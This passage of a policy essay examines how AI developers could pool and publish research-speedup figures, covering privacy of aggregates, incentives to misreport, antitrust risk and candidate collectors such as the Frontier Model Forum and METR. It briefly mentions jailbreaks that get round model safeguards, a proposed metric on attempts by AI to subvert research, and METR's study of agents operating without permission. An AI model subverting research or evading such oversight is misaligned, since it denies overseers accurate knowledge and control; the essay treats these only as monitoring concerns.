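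The handbook has a stricter version of the rule for rivals with this kind of background knowledge. If D can guess the combined total of A, B and C to within about 8%, it can estimate E's figure to within 10%. Guessing that accurately would be difficult today, since even METR's inside assessment of Anthropic produced only a wide range. It would be easier if developers published more figures and agreed on what they meant.

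### Medians, ranges and delay

If the pool in this example published the median (the middle figure) instead of the mean, it would be publishing C's exact figure, 1.6. The Government Analysis Function warns about this, because a median is always either one contributor's figure or the midpoint between two.

The median does hide E's figure. It rises from 1.55 to 1.6 when E joins, and would have done the same if E had reported 10. But C can compare the two medians with its own figure and work out that one of the original members reported exactly 1.5. Officials would also lose the most important fact in the data, that one developer is far ahead of the others.

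Publishing the lowest and highest figures would be worse, since the range "1.3 to 3.6" consists of two companies' exact results. A would also learn that it is last, and E that it is first.

Announcing only a wide range for the mean is much safer. If the pool announced that the mean was between 1.5 and 2.5 both before and after E joined, a reader could conclude only that E had reported no more than 6.5. Rounding the means to one decimal place would protect E much less, because a reader could then place E's figure between about 3.2 and 4.1.

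Even if only a band is published, readers can sometimes estimate the mean closely when it crosses a boundary. If they know that the mean moves slowly, and the published band changes to the one that starts at 2.5, they can infer that the mean is now just above 2.5. The collector should therefore set a few widely spaced boundaries in advance and keep to them.

Delay makes a developer's figure less useful to rivals, though they can still work it out. If the pool waited a year, the subtraction would still give 3.6, but E's rivals would be learning how fast E had worked a year earlier. Delay therefore works best together with a band, which limits what rivals can calculate.

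### Hiding the figures from the collector

In all these examples the collector sees every company's figure, and some developers may not trust anyone that much. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) describes a Boston pay study with the same problem. The city wanted to measure gender and racial pay gaps in more detail than census data allowed, and local employers promised to contribute payroll data. But the project stalled because the employers feared legal and commercial trouble if their data got out. The organisations that might have held the data also feared lawsuits.

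Boston University offered to solve the problem with secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing anyone their data. Each party splits its figure into random parts that add up to the true value, and sends each part to a different operator. With two operators, the five developers might split their figures like this:

| Developer | True figure | Part sent to operator 1 | Part sent to operator 2 |
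|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 7.4 | −6.1 |
| B | 1.5 | −2.8 | 4.3 |
| C | 1.6 | 5.1 | −3.5 |
| D | 2.0 | −6.7 | 8.7 |
| E | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Total | 10.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

Operator 1 sees five meaningless numbers that add up to 4.9, and operator 2 sees five that add up to 5.1. They exchange only these totals, add them to get 10.0, and publish the mean of 2.0. Real systems draw the parts from a much larger set of numbers, so that nobody can infer the true figure from one part alone.

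The method no longer hides each participant's figure if the operators combine everything they hold. In Boston, the university and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which runs the study, could in theory do this. Employers trust them not to because both would damage their reputations and risk being sued. The project took two years to launch, partly because the university had to explain the method to wary business leaders. The university also built a system that worked with ordinary web browsers and spreadsheets. AI developers would find the technology easy, but their lawyers might need as much persuading as Boston's employers did.

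By March 2016 the council had recruited 110 employers for the study, according to Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity*. An early report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes how Massachusetts has since adopted the technology for a state pay database.

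Secure computation protects the figures while the operators calculate the result, but it doesn't limit what the result reveals. A can still subtract its 1.3 from the total, and E's rivals can still compare the means before and after E joined. Baccarini and colleagues give the extreme case in which two people securely compute their average salary and each learns exactly what the other earns. An average hides each figure fairly well when it covers 110 employers, but not when it covers only five.

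A speedup pool should also avoid the Boston study's practice of privately showing each employer how it ranks against the others, without their names. Among five AI developers, E would learn that it was leading and A that it was last.

Secure computation would therefore reduce the danger that a collector leaks or misuses company figures, but it would do little about the antitrust risk, which depends mainly on what the members learn about each other.

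### Adding noise to the result

Differential privacy adds random noise to the published result to limit what it reveals. Changing one member's figure can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. The guarantee holds even against a rival that already knows the other four figures. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

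The amount of noise depends on how much one member could change the result. Suppose the pool accepts figures from 1 to 10 and treats anything higher as 10. If one of five members changed its figure from 1 to 10, the mean would rise by 9 / 5 = 1.8. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero, with scale 1.8 / ε. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, so with ε = 1 it is about 2.5.

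That is more than the mean, so the result would be nearly worthless. The published number would fall within 0.5 of the true mean only about 24% of the time. It would fall below 1 about 29% of the time, which would suggest that AI was slowing research down.

| Members | Accepted figures | ε | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 10 | 0.25 |
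| 128 | 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

More members would solve the problem, but bringing the noise down to 0.1 would take about 128, far more than there are frontier developers. The alternatives have serious drawbacks. NIST, the US standards institute, advises setting the upper limit as low as possible while changing very few of the real figures. A limit of 4 would suit this year's data, but if E reached 8 next year, the pool would record it as 4 and miss the acceleration officials were watching for. Raising ε to 10 makes the result usable but provides hardly any privacy guarantee, because one member's figure could then change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000.

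Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee, because twelve monthly results at ε = 1 add up to a privacy parameter of 12 over the year. Even a simpler statistic, the number of members whose research sped up, would need noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 on a count from 0 to 5. Differential privacy works well for large populations, but a pool of five is too small.

### When developers measure different things

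An average can also mislead if the developers measured different things. Suppose E's 3.6 is its speedup in writing code, while the other four report the speedup of their research as a whole. If coding used to take 40% of E's research time and nothing else has changed, E's overall speedup is only 1.4 by Amdahl's law. The true mean is then about 1.6 instead of 2.0, and E, which appeared to be well ahead, is the second slowest of the five.

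The baseline matters just as much. One developer may compare its current research speed with its speed without AI, and another with its speed using last year's tools. If last year's tools made research 1.5 times as fast as it was without AI, and this year's make it 1.2 times as fast as last year's did, the same company could truthfully report either 1.8 or 1.2.

These differences already exist in the companies' own safety rules. Chan and colleagues quote three definitions of dangerous research automation. Anthropic's threshold was two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. OpenAI's "High" level compared a model's effect with giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Google DeepMind referred to models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Only Anthropic's definition resembles a speedup figure, so a pool could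 not simply collect the numbers companies use for their thresholds.

A pool would also have to choose how to average. If each of the five developers had a year of research to do at the old pace, their combined five years of work would now take about 2.84 years, so together they would be working 1.76 times as fast. The ordinary mean of their speedups is 2.0. Both averages are valid, but switching from 2.0 to 1.76 between reports would look like a slowdown.

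Chan and colleagues warn that combining figures measured without standard methods could mislead, especially when the figures rest on opinion, as in staff surveys. They suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect the data in a standard way, which would be a large improvement.

### What five developers could publish

If developers used the same definition of speedup, the pool could safely publish a yearly range for the mean, such as "between 1.5 and 2.5". It could also report whether the mean had risen or fallen, provided it compared only developers that reported in both years, so that a newcomer did not change the result.

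The direction of the mean can mislead when one company's figure is far from the rest. If E's figure rose from 3.6 to 5.0 while the other four each fell by 0.3, without dropping below 1, the mean would rise slightly even though most of the figures had fallen. The pool could avoid this by reporting whether most members' figures had risen, which counts each company equally and reveals little about any one of them.

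These modest results still have uses. If all five companies told investors that AI had tripled their research speed while the pool's published mean was below 1.5, officials would have good reason to question the claims. A move into a higher band could prompt a government to demand detailed figures from each company or to review its emergency plans. Researchers could use several years of bands to test forecasts of how quickly automation would speed up AI research.

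A band is much less useful for detecting an emergency, because five developers at 2.0 have the same mean as four that average 1.6 and one at 3.6. The second case is far more worrying if the danger comes from whichever developer automates first. The pool could announce that at least one member had passed 3, but A, B, C and D would then know that a rival was far ahead, and might cut safety work to catch up. The collector could instead warn officials in confidence, giving them E's name and figure, and publish only the band.

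## Would developers join a pool and report truthfully?

A developer would join a voluntary speedup pool only if it expected to do better inside than outside. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, using models in which firms share information but don't collude. Sharing still affects profits in these models because each firm adjusts its own plans to what it learns.

### When sharing pays without collusion

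Whether developers would join a pool and report truthfully depends partly on how they compete. In quantity competition, each firm decides how much to supply and the market sets the price. In price competition, each firm sets a price and sells as much as customers will buy at that price. Developers' incentives also depend on whether they are uncertain about something common to all firms, such as the strength of demand, or private to each, such as its own costs.

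Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, found that two firms with similar products and uncertain demand will share information if they compete on price but not if they compete on quantity. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, also found that firms competing on quantity do not share information about demand. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, showed that the incentives reverse when the uncertainty is about each firm's own costs. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, also found that firms competing on quantity fully share firm-specific information.

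| What is unknown | Firms compete on quantity | Firms compete on price |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, common to all | Conceal | Share |
| Each firm's own costs | Share | Conceal |

Suppose developer A tells its rival B that demand will be strong. If they compete on quantity, B supplies more, which lowers the price and hurts A. If they compete on price, B charges more, and some of its customers move to A. Now suppose A reveals instead that its own costs are low. If they compete on quantity, B expects A to supply a lot and reduces its own supply, which helps A. If they compete on price, B expects A to charge a low price and lowers its own, which hurts A. News of weak demand or high costs has the opposite effects, but these matter less on average because A then has less to sell or earns less on each sale.

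Raith (1996) combined nearly all the earlier models into one. Currarini and Feri explain in *Information sharing in oligopoly* that he separated what rivals learn about the disclosing firm from what they learn about their own prospects. In his model, the disclosing firm always benefits when rivals learn about it. When rivals learn about their own prospects, the disclosing firm benefits if firms tend to match each other's moves, as with prices, but loses if one firm's expansion makes the others cut back.

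If developer A shares its speedup figure, its rival B learns how cheaply A can improve its models. B also gets some indication of how much AI tools could speed up its own research, since the two developers use similar methods. A may regret sharing if B responds by expanding.

AI developers compete on both quantity and price, since they order chips and data centres well in advance and set prices later. In a chapter of *The Pros and Cons*, published by Konkurrensverket, Sweden's competition authority, Vives describes petrol stations similarly, as competing on price in the short run and on capacity in the long run. Research speed mainly affects the long run, so quantity competition with private costs is a reasonable starting point, though it is also a case that favours sharing.

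### A two-firm example

Suppose developers A and B each choose how much AI service to supply, measured so that a better model counts as more output. A larger speedup lets a developer supply the same output at a lower cost. The market price is *a* − *q*_A − *q*_B, where *q*_A and *q*_B are their outputs, and normal unit costs are 3 below *a*. Each developer is equally likely to be fast, with unit costs 0.3 below normal, or slow, with unit costs 0.3 above normal, independently of the other. Call this cost shift *x*.

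A's profit is its output times its margin, or *q*_A(3 − *x*_A − *q*_A − *q*_B). A maximizes its profit by supplying *q*_A = (3 − *x*_A − *q*_B) / 2, which earns it *q*_A². At normal costs each developer supplies 1.

Without sharing, A plans for B's average output of 1 and supplies 1 − *x*_A/2. A supplies 1.15 and expects a profit of 1.3225 if it is fast, and supplies 0.85 and expects a profit of 0.7225 if it is slow. Its expected profit averages 1.0225 across the two cases.

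With sharing, each developer knows both costs, and solving the two equations together gives *q*_A = 1 − 2*x*_A/3 + *x*_B/3.

| A | B | A's output | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| Fast | Fast | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Slow | Slow | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Slow | Fast | 0.7 | 0.49 |

A now expects 1.45 if it is fast and 0.65 if it is slow, an average of 1.05. Of the total gain of 0.0275, 0.0175 comes from B knowing A's costs and 0.01 from A knowing B's. A developer that did not yet know its result would therefore agree to disclose that result even if it got nothing in return.

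The gain is under 3% of profit, and the legal risk of an exchange could easily outweigh it. Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, found more generally that when such firms can form a trade association to share cost information, only an industry-wide exchange is stable. Some group of firms could do better by changing any smaller arrangement.

In the example, sharing slightly reduces consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, from 2.0225 to 2.01. This happens because sharing makes total supply vary less, and customers gain more from plenty than they lose from scarcity. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) cites Shapiro for the same effect. The two firms gain more than customers lose, but a plaintiff could argue, without alleging collusion, that sharing harmed customers.

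### What changes once developers know their results

The average of 1.05 is a good reason to join only if a developer doesn't know whether it is fast or slow. Once it knows, a fast developer gains by sharing (1.45 compared with 1.3225), but a slow one loses (0.65 compared with 0.7225) and would rather stay out.

But if fast developers always report, B can conclude that a silent A is slow, so A's silence no longer hides its speed. Economists call this unravelling. With several possible speeds, the fastest firm reports first, then the next fastest has to report to distinguish itself from the slower firms, and so on until only the slowest has nothing to gain by reporting.

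Unravelling works only if firms can prove what they report. Vives adds in his chapter for Konkurrensverket that it can fail when rivals can't tell whether a firm has the information. A slow developer could claim never to have measured its speedup, which would be believable while developers all use different measures. It might even avoid measuring it. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) modelled two firms that compete on price and found that they invest too little in learning about costs. A pool could address this by requiring every member to make the same measurement on the same schedule.

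A fast developer may also prefer not to report its speedup. Jansen (2012), in *Beyond the Need to Boast*, showed that an efficient firm may conceal its costs when it has a chance to drive its competitors out of the market. Developers who expect an early lead in automated research to become decisive may believe they have that chance.

### Why a slow developer would exaggerate

Suppose that nobody can check the reports and that B believes them. If a slow A claims to be fast, B supplies 0.2 less than it would if it knew the truth. A can then supply more and earn 0.82 on average, compared with 0.65 for an honest report. B has the same incentive to lie, so both would claim to be fast, neither would believe the other, and they would earn the same profits as without sharing.

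Ziv proved this in 1993 for two firms with private costs. In *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (2014), Goltsman and Pavlov extended the result to more general costs and demand. They also showed that several rounds of talks don't help if the firms know in advance when the talks will end.

Publishing only an average would make no difference with two firms, since each can subtract its own figure. A larger pool may not prevent false reports either. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, assumed honest reports partly because a single firm can hardly distort an industry total, but that assumption is doubtful for cost figures. In the example, a firm's best output depends only on its own costs and the total costs of all firms, so an exact average gives it all the information it needs. If five such firms shared an average and a slow one claimed to be fast, each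 rival would cut its output by only 0.1, but the four together would cut 0.4, twice as much as B alone.

A less exact result reduces the temptation to misreport. Goltsman and Pavlov describe a neutral third party that collects both firms' cost reports and makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A firm that falsely claims low costs makes its rival more cautious, but it learns nothing about the rival's costs, because the third party stays silent whatever the rival reported. In some markets, this makes honest reporting more profitable than lying.

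In the two-firm example, publishing only a wide band would not quite be enough to make firm A report truthfully. If A were slow, it would earn 0.70 by telling the truth and 0.75 by lying. But the gain from lying would fall from 0.17 to 0.05, so a pool that published only a wide band to protect its members' figures would probably get more honest reports too. Goltsman and Pavlov note a possible precedent in the Sugar Institute, a cartel of US refiners between 1928 and 1936, which may have kept members' data confidential to encourage accurate reports.

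### Pressures the example leaves out

The example assumes that B can't copy A's methods. Suppose instead that learning A is fast helps a slow B find out why and close half the cost gap. A fast A would then earn 1.325 by sharing, almost the same as without sharing, and any further imitation would leave it worse off. A slow developer would now expect 0.81 from sharing instead of 0.65, so it would want to join. Imitation can therefore reverse which developers favour a pool, especially one that collects detailed breakdowns.

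Regulation instead encourages developers to understate their speedups. A developer with a speedup of 3 has a reason to report 2, because the higher figure may invite inspections or a limit on its research. The fastest developers have the strongest reason to underreport, and officials need their figures most.

Recruitment and fundraising give developers reasons to report high speedups. Researchers may want to work where the tools are best, and investors may pay more for a company that appears to be automating its research. A high figure might put off some junior researchers, however, if it suggested that their jobs would soon disappear.

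Because these pressures conflict, a collector could not correct the average by assuming that everyone exaggerates. A developer with a small speedup might overstate it to impress investors, while one with a large speedup might understate it to avoid regulation. The published figures would then be closer together than the true speedups.

### Results for members only, or for everyone

Of 64 trade associations that Kirby surveyed, 24 ran an information exchange, and eight of those gave the combined results only to firms that contributed. Her model shows why limiting results to contributors can matter. Firms in the model compete on quantity, and each has a rough estimate of demand. Kirby found that all of them profit from sharing if their marginal costs rise steeply enough as they produce more, although earlier economists had expected such firms not to share. With five firms, sharing is always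 profitable if an extra unit raises a firm's marginal cost at least four times as much as it lowers the market price. Developers short of chips and electricity might face costs that rise this steeply.

In Vives's 1984 model, firms sometimes don't share even when all of them would profit from it, because each receives the results whether or not it contributes. Under Kirby's members-only rule, a firm that stays out loses access, and sharing becomes stable whenever it benefits everyone. The access rule doesn't always matter, though. *The Perils of Sharing Information in a Trade Association* finds that retailers who buy from one manufacturer will share under either policy as long as the wholesale price doesn't change in response.

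For a slow developer in the two-firm example, the access rule matters much less than what B reads into its absence.

| A slow developer's choice | Profit if B draws no conclusion from A's absence | Profit if B concludes that A is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Stay out while everyone gets the results | 0.7325 | 0.65 |
| Stay out while only members get the results | 0.7225 | 0.64 |

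Without access, the slow developer is worse off by just 0.01. That is far too little to make it join if its absence goes unnoticed, but it can be decisive if B assumes the worst.

Restricting the data to members also raises the antitrust risk, because it hides the data from customers and resembles Agri Stats' "give-to-get" policy. The OECD considers benefits more likely when information also reaches people other than competitors. A members-only pool would defeat the purpose of informing the public.

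It would be better to publish the results for everyone and name the developers that contributed, so that absences are visible and developers have a reason to join. Naming them has a legal drawback, since the Agri Stats settlement forbids most reports from revealing who took part. But that settlement concerned detailed commercial data, and a list of contributors to a wide yearly range would reveal much less to rivals.

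An open pool would still have to compete with private deals. Currarini and Feri found that when firms are uncertain about demand, two of them may gain by sharing only with each other, even where an industry-wide pool would not be profitable. The two can use what they learn to predict what the excluded firms will do, while those firms' behaviour doesn't change. Two leading developers might prefer such a swap to an open pool, and the swap would be much harder to defend in court.

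### Audits, penalties and early commitment

Vives suggests that authorities can encourage useful exchanges by letting trade associations audit their members' reports. An audit deters a false report only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from lying. In the two-firm example, that gain is 0.17 when exact figures are shared. If auditors catch a quarter of false reports, the penalty must be at least 0.68, which is more than a slow developer's entire expected profit. With Goltsman and Pavlov's less exact announcement, a penalty of about 0.21 would be enough.

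Goltsman and Pavlov cite Ziv's warning that a contract between rivals to punish false reports could itself break antitrust law. Audits also need care, because cartels have used them. The Konkurrensverket volume lists a European cartel in insulated heating pipes that had an external auditor check its members' data. A pool's auditor should therefore report errors to the collector, not to other members. If deterring false reports requires a heavy fine, setting it by law would avoid an agreement among competitors.

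Ziv's alternative was for firms to prove their claims by deliberately wasting money, which a slow firm could not afford. In the example, a fast developer would have to waste 0.17 to be believed but would gain only 0.1275 from sharing, so it would do better to stay silent.

Committing early is more promising. If developers sign up before they know their results, those that turn out to be slow can't selectively stay out. Developers can have some idea of their results and still gain from joining. If B thinks A is equally likely to be fast or slow, A gains on average from joining as long as it puts its own chance of being fast above about 36%.

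Frontier developers already have a fair idea of how they compare with rivals, so a one-year commitment might attract only those who expect good results. A commitment of several years would be fairer, because the leader could change during that time, but it would have to bind members who later regretted it. The contract should also require a departing member to keep reporting until the end of the term, since its exit would shift the mean and could reveal its figure.

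## Who could run the pool?

A speedup pool needs a collector that developers trust with their figures and that outsiders trust to check them. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate because its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already share safety information through it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It does not lobby. Representatives of its members sit on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

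In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards.
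- Threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and information about who may be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The examples are helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, attacking computer systems, and model autonomy.

The members share this information only with one another and may use it only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards and planning for incidents. If OpenAI learned of a jailbreak that worked on Google's models, it could use that information to protect its own models but not to win over Google's customers.

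Much less is known about how the Frontier Model Forum deals with antitrust risk. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems to ensure compliance, but its public accounts don't explain how they work, including whether a lawyer reviews each item before other members see it. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved their safety measures as a result, though this is a self-assessment.

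*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported in April that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect distillation of their models. Two months later, the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) said that companies need to know what security information antitrust and export control law let them share, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. If the Forum finds the law unclear when its members are defending themselves against outsiders, it will probably be more cautious about sharing figures on how well its members are competing with each other.

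### Could the Forum's agreement cover speedup figures?

The closest category is capabilities of concern, because it includes model autonomy. If developer A found that its new model could run a two-week research project with no human help, A could probably share that finding under the agreement, because it concerns what the model can do on its own.

A report that AI has doubled Developer A's research speed is harder to fit in. The doubling depends on A's chips, staff and organisation as well as its models, and a rival with the same model might work only 1.3 times as fast. Writing safety policies is one of the nine permitted uses, and Developer A could argue that members need each other's figures to do it, but a developer can set its own threshold for dangerous automation without knowing how fast its rivals are working.

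The agreement would also send the speedup figures to the wrong people. Members need the exact text of a jailbreak to defend against it, so it makes sense for the Forum to give them the details and tell the public very little. But officials and the public need the speedup figures, and rivals should learn as little as possible about each other.

A speedup pool would therefore need a separate agreement. The Forum could help pay for it and encourage members to join, but it should not hold the figures, because the members' representatives oversee its work. SpaceXAI is also not a member. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier companies outside its membership, which might eventually help.

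### How other industries pool their data

The Forum's brief suggests learning from aviation and nuclear energy. Both industries have long shared safety information, but chip makers are a closer comparison for sharing commercial figures.

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) is a non-profit that collects chip makers' monthly sales by product and region and gives members industry totals. Outsiders can buy its statistics, and the US Semiconductor Industry Association publishes a three-month average of worldwide sales. WSTS has no special antitrust exemption, so its legal safety depends mostly on combining the figures. That works well for total chip sales, because many companies contribute, but would work badly for a product that only two companies make. Members' representatives also meet twice a year to forecast the market. AI developers shouldn't copy this, since a joint forecast of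 research speed could easily turn into a discussion of their plans.

The US Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme collects data from aircraft recorders and voluntary reports from pilots and other staff. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and removes details that identify the airline. The Federal Aviation Administration and the airlines then see combined results. An airline might learn that its planes approach the runway too fast more often than the industry average. Federal law protects the data from public-records requests, but that protection is not an antitrust exemption. ASIAS has less need for an exemption than a speedup pool would, because an airline can learn almost nothing about a rival's fares from its landing data.

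US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and collects data, including on unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. Each operator gets a detailed report and a rating. At private meetings, INPO has shown chief executives how their plants rank against one another, which puts pressure on the worst performers. The public does not see the ratings. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold INPO reports that it had received voluntarily. INPO has no general antitrust exemption.

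INPO's rankings have been less of a competition problem because many US electricity companies traditionally served separate areas and had little to lose by helping each other improve. If AI developers were ranked by research speed, each would learn which rivals it had to beat. ASIAS is a better model for a speedup pool, because an independent organisation holds the raw data and neither the regulator nor the other companies can see whose data it is. However, its anonymity relies on having dozens of airlines, and removing the names from five AI developers' figures would protect them much less.

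### Reporting to a government

Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments and suggest starting with four metrics: AI use in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the compute split and capital share. Reporting these metrics only to a government, even the compute split, does not involve an agreement with a competitor. Officials would also see each developer's figures, so they could tell whether one was far ahead.

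Under this design, companies have a reason to understate automation, and they may also worry that a public-records request will expose what they report. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when such requests could expose information that companies supply voluntarily. A government can also do harm by publishing too much, as Denmark did with concrete prices, so it should release only broad combined results, as a private pool should.

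California already has part of such a system. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents.

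The California law doesn't require a speedup figure. A developer can hardly assess the risks of using AI for its own research without knowing roughly how much of that work AI does, so some evidence of automation may reach the state anyway. The state could add a standard speedup figure to the summaries, but it would need stricter rules for publishing those figures than for publishing anonymised incident reports.

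More ambitious proposals appeared in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a California plan for independent monitors at AI developers and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Independent monitors could check speedup figures where the data are kept, making it much harder for a company to understate them.

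The EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to record how much computing they used in training and give that information to the EU's AI Office on request. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and officials must protect trade secrets. This information doesn't include a speedup figure, but it could help officials check one. If a developer credited AI with doubling its rate of progress in a year when it also tripled its training compute, officials would have good reason to ask how much of the gain came from the extra compute.

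### Independent evaluators

An evaluator can examine a developer's data without combining it with rivals' data. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot that came close to pooled reporting. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and to non-public information about how they used AI and how fast they were progressing. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, let the company decide which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and then published an industry report that none of the companies could veto.

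The pilot concerned the risk that AI agents might operate without permission, but METR could use much of the same process to measure speedup. It had already planned to combine company assessments into public reports on the whole industry (METR, 2025). It also has experience handling secrets, and its policy sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026).

METR made concessions to get this access. Any company could leave the pilot without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its information. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its findings. These were sensible terms for a first attempt. In a speedup pool, though, a right to leave secretly would let a developer withdraw whenever its result was awkward, and readers could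 not conclude anything from its absence.

METR's later study of Anthropic went deeper but covered only one company. According to Lorica, METR interviewed roughly 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. METR was free to say when redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

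The study also shows why a pool should fix the form of its results in advance. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators behind Anthropic's public statement "not yet by a factor of 2". If Anthropic had agreed beforehand to report only a range, such as 1.5 to 2.5, it could not have chosen a flattering phrase, and it would have revealed less than the exact number does.

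Evaluator access is gradually becoming more common. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *AI #195* that OpenAI now has "somewhat embedded evaluators". The antitrust risk is low if several developers hire the same evaluator separately, each for its own reasons. It rises if they agree among themselves to hire it, or if each joins only if the others do, because a plaintiff could then argue that the evaluator is the hub of a single agreement.

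### Outside surveys and separate publication

Researchers can also survey developers' employees directly. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026 about how they use AI tools at work, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A survey like this needs no agreement between developers, and no company can edit the results.

Reliable answers about each company are hard to get from an outside survey. Suppose 350 people, split evenly among five developers, estimated their own speedup, and the estimates at each company had a standard deviation of 1. Each company's average would have a margin of error of about ±0.23, which is small enough to distinguish a speedup of 1.3 from one of 2.0. But that assumes the 70 people who answered were typical of their company. Enthusiasts may be more likely to reply, and confidentiality agreements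 may keep the best-informed people from replying. An outside survey is therefore more useful as a check on other figures than as a replacement for them.

Each developer can also keep publishing its own figures, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now. The public then sees results for individual companies, which a pool would hide, but each company chooses what to measure and when to release it. An outside body could publish a standard definition of speedup that any developer was free to adopt. Those that did would produce comparable figures without exchanging anything in private.

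### Five designs compared

The ratings below assume that each design measures the same kind of speedup, and that the industry pool and the government publish only broad combined results.

| Design | Antitrust exposure | Proprietary cost | Accuracy | Usefulness to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange between developers | High | High, since rivals get exact figures | Low, because nobody checks the figures | Almost none |
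| Industry pool | Moderate, or fairly low with delay and wide ranges | Low | Moderate to high if the collector can audit | Moderate: shows the trend but hides the leader |
| Government collector | Low if each developer reports separately | Low unless the data leak | High if the law requires audits, otherwise doubtful | High for officials, moderate for the public |
| Independent evaluator | Low if each developer hires it separately | Low to moderate, depending on what it publishes | High with good access | High, but redactions can reduce it |
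| Separate publication | Low if the decisions are independent | High for detailed figures, lower for headlines | Low to moderate | Moderate: names companies, but the figures are hard to compare |

Direct exchange between developers is the worst choice in every respect. A government collector is best for officials who need to know which developer is ahead, but a compulsory system needs new legislation, and under a voluntary one companies have little reason to report a high figure. An evaluator can start sooner and can explain what a number means, which readers can't learn from a range published by a pool.

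An industry pool can also begin without new legislation, and it would give the public a comparable figure every year. Its main disadvantage is that it requires an agreement among competitors. Of the other designs, only direct exchange also requires one. A pool is therefore worth having only if it produces something the other designs don't, most likely a regular series that covers nearly all the leading developers and that no single company can time or edit.

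### The strongest version of an industry pool

A pool with the best chance of working would combine an independent evaluator's access with strict limits on what comes out. It could run as follows:

1. Independent researchers write the definition in public, and anyone can comment. The figure might be the time a year's research would have taken with the AI tools of 2024, divided by the time it actually took. One respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standards organisation could work on AI safety within current antitrust law, and writing this definition would suit one well. The pool collects nothing about pay, spending, compute plans or release dates.

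2. An evaluator or accounting firm with no commercial ties to the members collects the data, under a separate contract with each of them. It asks the same survey questions at every company and compares the answers with internal logs and model test results. The members pay a fixed fee in advance, so the collector's income does not depend on what it finds.

3. At least five developers commit themselves for several years, and the collector publishes nothing if fewer than five report. All six Forum members could join, though the pool should be open to any frontier developer, with newcomers entering in groups. No member can redact the result or leave in secret.

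4. The collector publishes each calendar year's result on 1 July of the next year. The result for 2027 would appear in July 2028, when the underlying data were between six and 18 months old. A shorter delay would make the result more useful to rivals planning their next move, while a longer one would leave the public with little more than history.

5. The public result consists of the mean as a wide range, a statement of whether most members' figures rose, and a list of contributors. The collector sets the ranges in advance, for example 1 to 1.5, 1.5 to 2.5, 2.5 to 4, and above 4. Members receive nothing that the public does not, and nobody tells them how they rank.

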